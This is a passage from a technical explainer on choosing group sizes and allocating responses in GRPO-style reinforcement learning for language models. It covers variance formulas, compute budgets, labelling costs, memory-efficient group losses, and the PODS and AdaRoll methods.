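Pairs are better than groups of 16 in the first case, but in the second they would need 77 percent more responses to reach the same variance. A developer who doesn't know the ratio could choose K = 8, which is at most 14 percent worse than the best size in either case. The variance changes slowly near its minimum, which may help explain why Wei and colleagues found K = 16 to be at or near the best group size for GRPO with 4,096 responses per update.

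Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give an exact version for updates that don't divide by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{c_1}{n}+\frac{c_2}{nK}+\frac{c_3}{nK(K-1)}$$

Here $c_1$ is the variance between prompts, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain if each prompt's expected reward were known, and $c_3$ comes from estimating that reward from the other responses. The simpler formula is the case $c_2 = c_3 = w$. With a fixed total number of responses, the middle term does not depend on $K$, so the best $K$ is $1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$.

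Even the exact version of the formula describes only a single update on fresh responses. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes K also change how much weight each prompt gets. The formula also assumes that new prompts are always available at no cost and that the least noisy update is the most useful.

The best group size measured in experiments is often larger than the usual 8 or 16. In one test in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), it was 32 at all but one of the training steps examined, which implies that $c_3$ is about 960 times $c_1$. On the MATH problems, it was mostly 64 but rose to 128 as the budget grew. In the formula, the best size doesn't depend on the budget. Gong and colleagues measured the error at four points in training on each of four datasets and found that the best group size varied with both the dataset and the stage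 of training.

They therefore estimate the ratio during training, but the estimate is sensitive to noise. Suppose the true values are $b=1$ and $w=225$, so the best K is 16, and a developer samples a trial batch with 16 responses per prompt. The variance of the group gradients will be $1+225/15=16$, of which 15 is noise within prompts. Taking 16 as the value of $b$ would give a best K of about 5. Subtracting the expected noise of 15 corrects this on average, but if the measured variance is 15.2, the estimate of $b$ falls to 0.2 and the best K rises to about 35. Gong and colleagues handle this by penalising group sizes whose estimated error is uncertain. They take a trial batch at the start, at step 25 and then every 50 steps from step 50. On mathematics, programming and synthetic puzzles, they report that models trained this way consistently beat those trained with a fixed group size, for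 a modest increase in training time.

### From one update to a whole run

Over a whole training run, a fixed budget can also go toward more updates. The total number of responses is the number of prompts per update, times K, times the number of updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied all three together in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO-style updates, trying 32 to 1,024 prompts per update and values of K from 8 to 2,048. The main experiments used an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved the easy problems in 30 to 60 percent of attempts and the hard ones in at most one of 16.

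With 32 prompts per update, the best K rose as the total budget grew and then stopped rising. Training with small groups improved the model quickly at first but levelled off early, while training with large groups kept improving it for longer. On the easy problems, no K above 512 did better than 512, even with the largest budgets. On the hard problems, the best K stopped rising sooner and at a smaller value. The extra responses made the model more reliable on easy problems where it already succeeded some of the time, and turned up rare right answers on hard problems.

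When Cheng and colleagues instead limited the number of responses per update, more prompts worked better for small total budgets and more responses per prompt for large ones. The number of prompts had little effect within a moderate range. On the hard problems, the best split also depended on whether they measured average success or the chance of solving a problem at least once.

The variance formula doesn't predict that the best K grows with the budget, because it leaves out the number of updates. A short run probably does best with many rough updates, since the policy has a lot to learn and most directions help. Late in a long run, noise limits further progress. The two sets also contained only 5,000 and 6,000 problems, so a large budget soon uses them all, leaving no new prompts to choose over more responses. Cheng and colleagues also attribute the levelling-off at K = 512 to the fixed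 problem set and model, and caution that the exact value will differ elsewhere. Their findings agree with Wu and colleagues' good results from pairs on a small budget, but Cheng and colleagues tested no group smaller than eight.

### Generating, labelling and training

So far every response has cost the same and prompts have been free. Suppose instead that each prompt costs $a$ before anyone generates or judges a response to it, and each response costs $c$. A budget then buys $n$ prompts at $a+cK$ each, and minimising the variance as before gives

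$$K=1+\sqrt{\frac{w}{b}\Big(1+\frac{a}{c}\Big)}$$

If a prompt costs as much as three responses, the best K rises from 4 to 7 in the first case above and from 16 to 31 in the second. Expensive prompts, such as new mathematics problems with checked solutions, therefore favour larger groups.

When generation uses most of the budget, as in reinforcement learning with long answers, $a$ is usually small and the original formula applies. There is then little reason to discard a response, because labelling it and training on it use little of the budget.

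When people judge the responses, reading the prompt is a cost that the whole group shares. Suppose a labeler needs three minutes to read a long document and one minute for each summary of it. The Fisher information formulas from earlier then give the following yields, in the same units as before:

| K | Minutes per prompt | Winner only, units per hour | Full ranking, units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
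| 2 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.4 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 11 | 4.8 | 28.8 |

For winner-only labels, the best group size is $1+\sqrt{1+a/c}$, which is 3 here and 2 when the prompt takes no time to read, so sharing the reading time among more responses helps only slightly. With full rankings, the yield keeps rising with group size, but the table leaves out the time needed to order the responses and the mistakes people make in long lists. It also treats information about one prompt as equal to information about another, so it overstates the value of large groups when prompts differ a lot.

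If labels cost much more than responses, a developer can generate more responses than anyone labels. *D2PO* (2024) puts the cost of 500 preference labels from GPT-4 at $60, or 12 cents each. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) proposes sampling many responses, picking a few (two, for instance) that are good and unlike one another, and paying only to compare those. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests selection among prompts and among responses, with 175 labels in each task. In one task, the researchers generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting pairs to label. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one pair from each group. The additional prompts or responses serve only to make the labelled pairs more informative.

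*D2PO* gets more out of the purchased labels in another way, by training a reward model on them and using it to label further responses. On a toy task, this method needed 100 purchased labels to reach a score that took 300 without it.

### How to compute a group loss

Training on a response takes a forward pass, which computes the response's probability, and a backward pass, which uses the stored intermediate results to compute the gradient. With a group loss, each response's gradient depends on the scores of the others, so the obvious implementation stores the intermediate results for the whole group until it has computed the loss. Each additional response of the same length adds about the same amount of data, so memory use should grow roughly in proportion to K, although Leng and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Even proportional growth is a problem, because a few long responses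 can fill a chip's memory.

The all-pairs loss can also be computed one pair at a time. This keeps memory use low, but the model has to process each response again for every pair that contains it. If half of the $K$ responses are good and half are bad, there are $K^2/4$ pairs of one good and one bad response. For $K = 16$, that makes 64 pairs, which take 128 forward passes and as many backward passes, instead of 16 of each.

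The method of Leng and colleagues avoids both problems by using the chain rule:

$$\nabla L=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\,\nabla s_i$$

The first factor in each term is a single number, and it depends only on the K scores. The method has three steps.

1. Run every response forward without storing the intermediate results, and compute its implicit score.
2. Use the scores to compute the coefficient $c_i=\partial L/\partial s_i$ of each response.
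3. Treat the coefficients as constants and train on the loss $\sum_i c_i s_i$, one response at a time, adding up the gradients before changing the weights.

For the four answers to 17 × 24 with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the winner softmax gives coefficients of −0.545, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. The third step then minimises $-0.545\,s_A+0.276\,s_B+0.167\,s_C+0.102\,s_D$, and no term in this sum depends on another response. For a group of 16, the three approaches compare as follows:

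| Implementation | Responses in memory at once | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group together | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Separate pairs | 2 | 128 | 128 |
| Two-pass method | 1 | 32 | 16 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds about a third to the computation needed for training. Leng and colleagues timed the three versions of the all-pairs loss with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 chip. The first ran out of memory with large groups or long responses, and the second became very slow. The two-pass method kept memory use nearly constant as K grew and was only modestly slower than the first.

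The gradient is exact only for the current weights, so a developer has to recompute the coefficients before every update. Optimisers that use second derivatives would also behave differently, but common optimisers such as AdamW do not use them.

With this method, a softmax loss takes practically the same compute as an all-pairs loss, because the two differ only in some arithmetic on K numbers. Compute is therefore no reason to prefer either one. GRPO never needed the extra pass, because its advantages depend only on the rewards, which are fixed before training on the group begins.

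### Generating many responses and training on a few

The formulas above assume that the policy trains on every response it generates. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), which trains on only some of them. A chip can generate many responses in parallel in relatively little extra time, but training on them all can exhaust its memory. With a 3-billion-parameter model on eight A100 chips, increasing the number of responses per chip from 8 to 512 cut the generation time per token 21-fold, but training ran out of memory above 32 responses per chip.

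PODS generates $K$ responses to a prompt and keeps the $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance. Xu and colleagues prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring responses and some of the lowest-scoring ones. PODS can therefore find it by sorting the responses by reward and checking each way to divide the $m$ places between the highest and the lowest. With right-or-wrong rewards, the subset is half right and half wrong, or as close to that as the group allows. GRPO then computes the advantages from the subset alone.

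This selection also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose three of 64 responses are correct. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.21 in the full group, but 0.39 in a subset of 16 with three correct responses and 13 wrong ones. By the identity from the previous section, GRPO's step is proportional to this standard deviation, so PODS nearly doubles the step on this prompt. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, both standard deviations are 0.5. Part of any improvement could therefore come from the extra weight on hard and easy prompts, and a developer could also add that weight without discarding responses.

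Xu and colleagues compared PODS with GRPO in six settings, using models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry questions. PODS reached 99 percent of GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster. In the four settings with a single chip, plain GRPO generated 8 or 16 responses per prompt and trained on all of them, while PODS generated 32 or 64 and trained on a quarter of them. The speed-ups in these settings, of 1.8 to 3.0 times, reflect both generating more responses and selecting which ones to train on. In the setting with the largest speed-up, PODS also trained on twice as many responses per prompt as GRPO. In the other two settings, both methods generated 512 responses per prompt, and PODS was 1.7 times faster because it trained on only 128 of them.

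On school mathematics with one chip, a pool of around 64 generated responses worked best. Results got worse above 128 because generation slowed down and the additional responses added little variety. The size of the subset selected from the pool mattered less until it fell to four or below. Selecting the subset by variance worked better than selecting at random, spreading the choice evenly over the reward distribution, or keeping only the responses with the highest rewards.

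These gains depend on training using a large share of the total computing power. The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, which write much longer answers, generation took 5 to 14 times as much computing power as training, so even eliminating training would save only 7 to 17 percent of the total. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that processing more prompts with fewer responses each might bring similar gains where prompt variety matters.

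### Giving different prompts different numbers of responses

Under Bay and Yearick's rule, prompts of medium difficulty need far fewer responses than very easy or very hard ones. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) propose AdaRoll, which keeps the total number of responses fixed and chooses after each response which prompt should get the next one.

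AdaRoll initially treats all success rates for a prompt as equally likely. After $r$ right answers in $t$ attempts, it estimates the success rate as $(r+1)/(t+2)$, so three failures in a row give an estimate of one in five. It tries to maximize the smallest reward variance in the batch. A single silent group has zero variance and brings the whole score to zero, so the method keeps sampling such prompts in case a new response gets a different reward. The researchers compute the best choice at every point once before training, working backward from the situations in which the budget is used up, and store the choices in a table.

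Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tested AdaRoll with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets, a logic dataset and a commonsense dataset, with an average of eight responses per prompt. It improved GRPO, Dr.GRPO and DAPO in all 42 comparisons. The gains over GRPO ranged from 0.15 to 11.2 points, with a median of about 3.5. The largest was on the commonsense test, which had only 170 questions, judging by the printed scores, so 11.2 points is 19 more correct answers. The gains were larger on datasets whose problems varied more in difficulty, as expected if the benefit comes from matching K to the prompt.

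The choice of goal matters, however. The researchers tried six, including the total variance and the number of prompts with at least one right answer. Of the five they didn't adopt, four did worse than plain GRPO in at least one test, and all but one of these failures involved the smallest model. The goal they adopted came first most often, but they chose it by comparing accuracy on the test questions, which probably makes the reported gains over GRPO a little too large. This goal also had a questionable side effect in sample batches, where AdaRoll generated far more than eight responses for many problems that the model always solved, in search of a rare mistake, and fewer for problems with mixed results.

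The method is also hard to scale. With four prompts and 16 responses, the size used on each chip for the largest model, the table has to cover about 735,000 situations; with eight prompts and 32 responses, it would have to cover more than two trillion. A developer with hundreds of prompts per update would need to split them into small batches or use an approximate rule. Waiting for one result before choosing the next prompt also limits how many responses a chip can generate in parallel, whereas PODS takes advantage of parallel generation.
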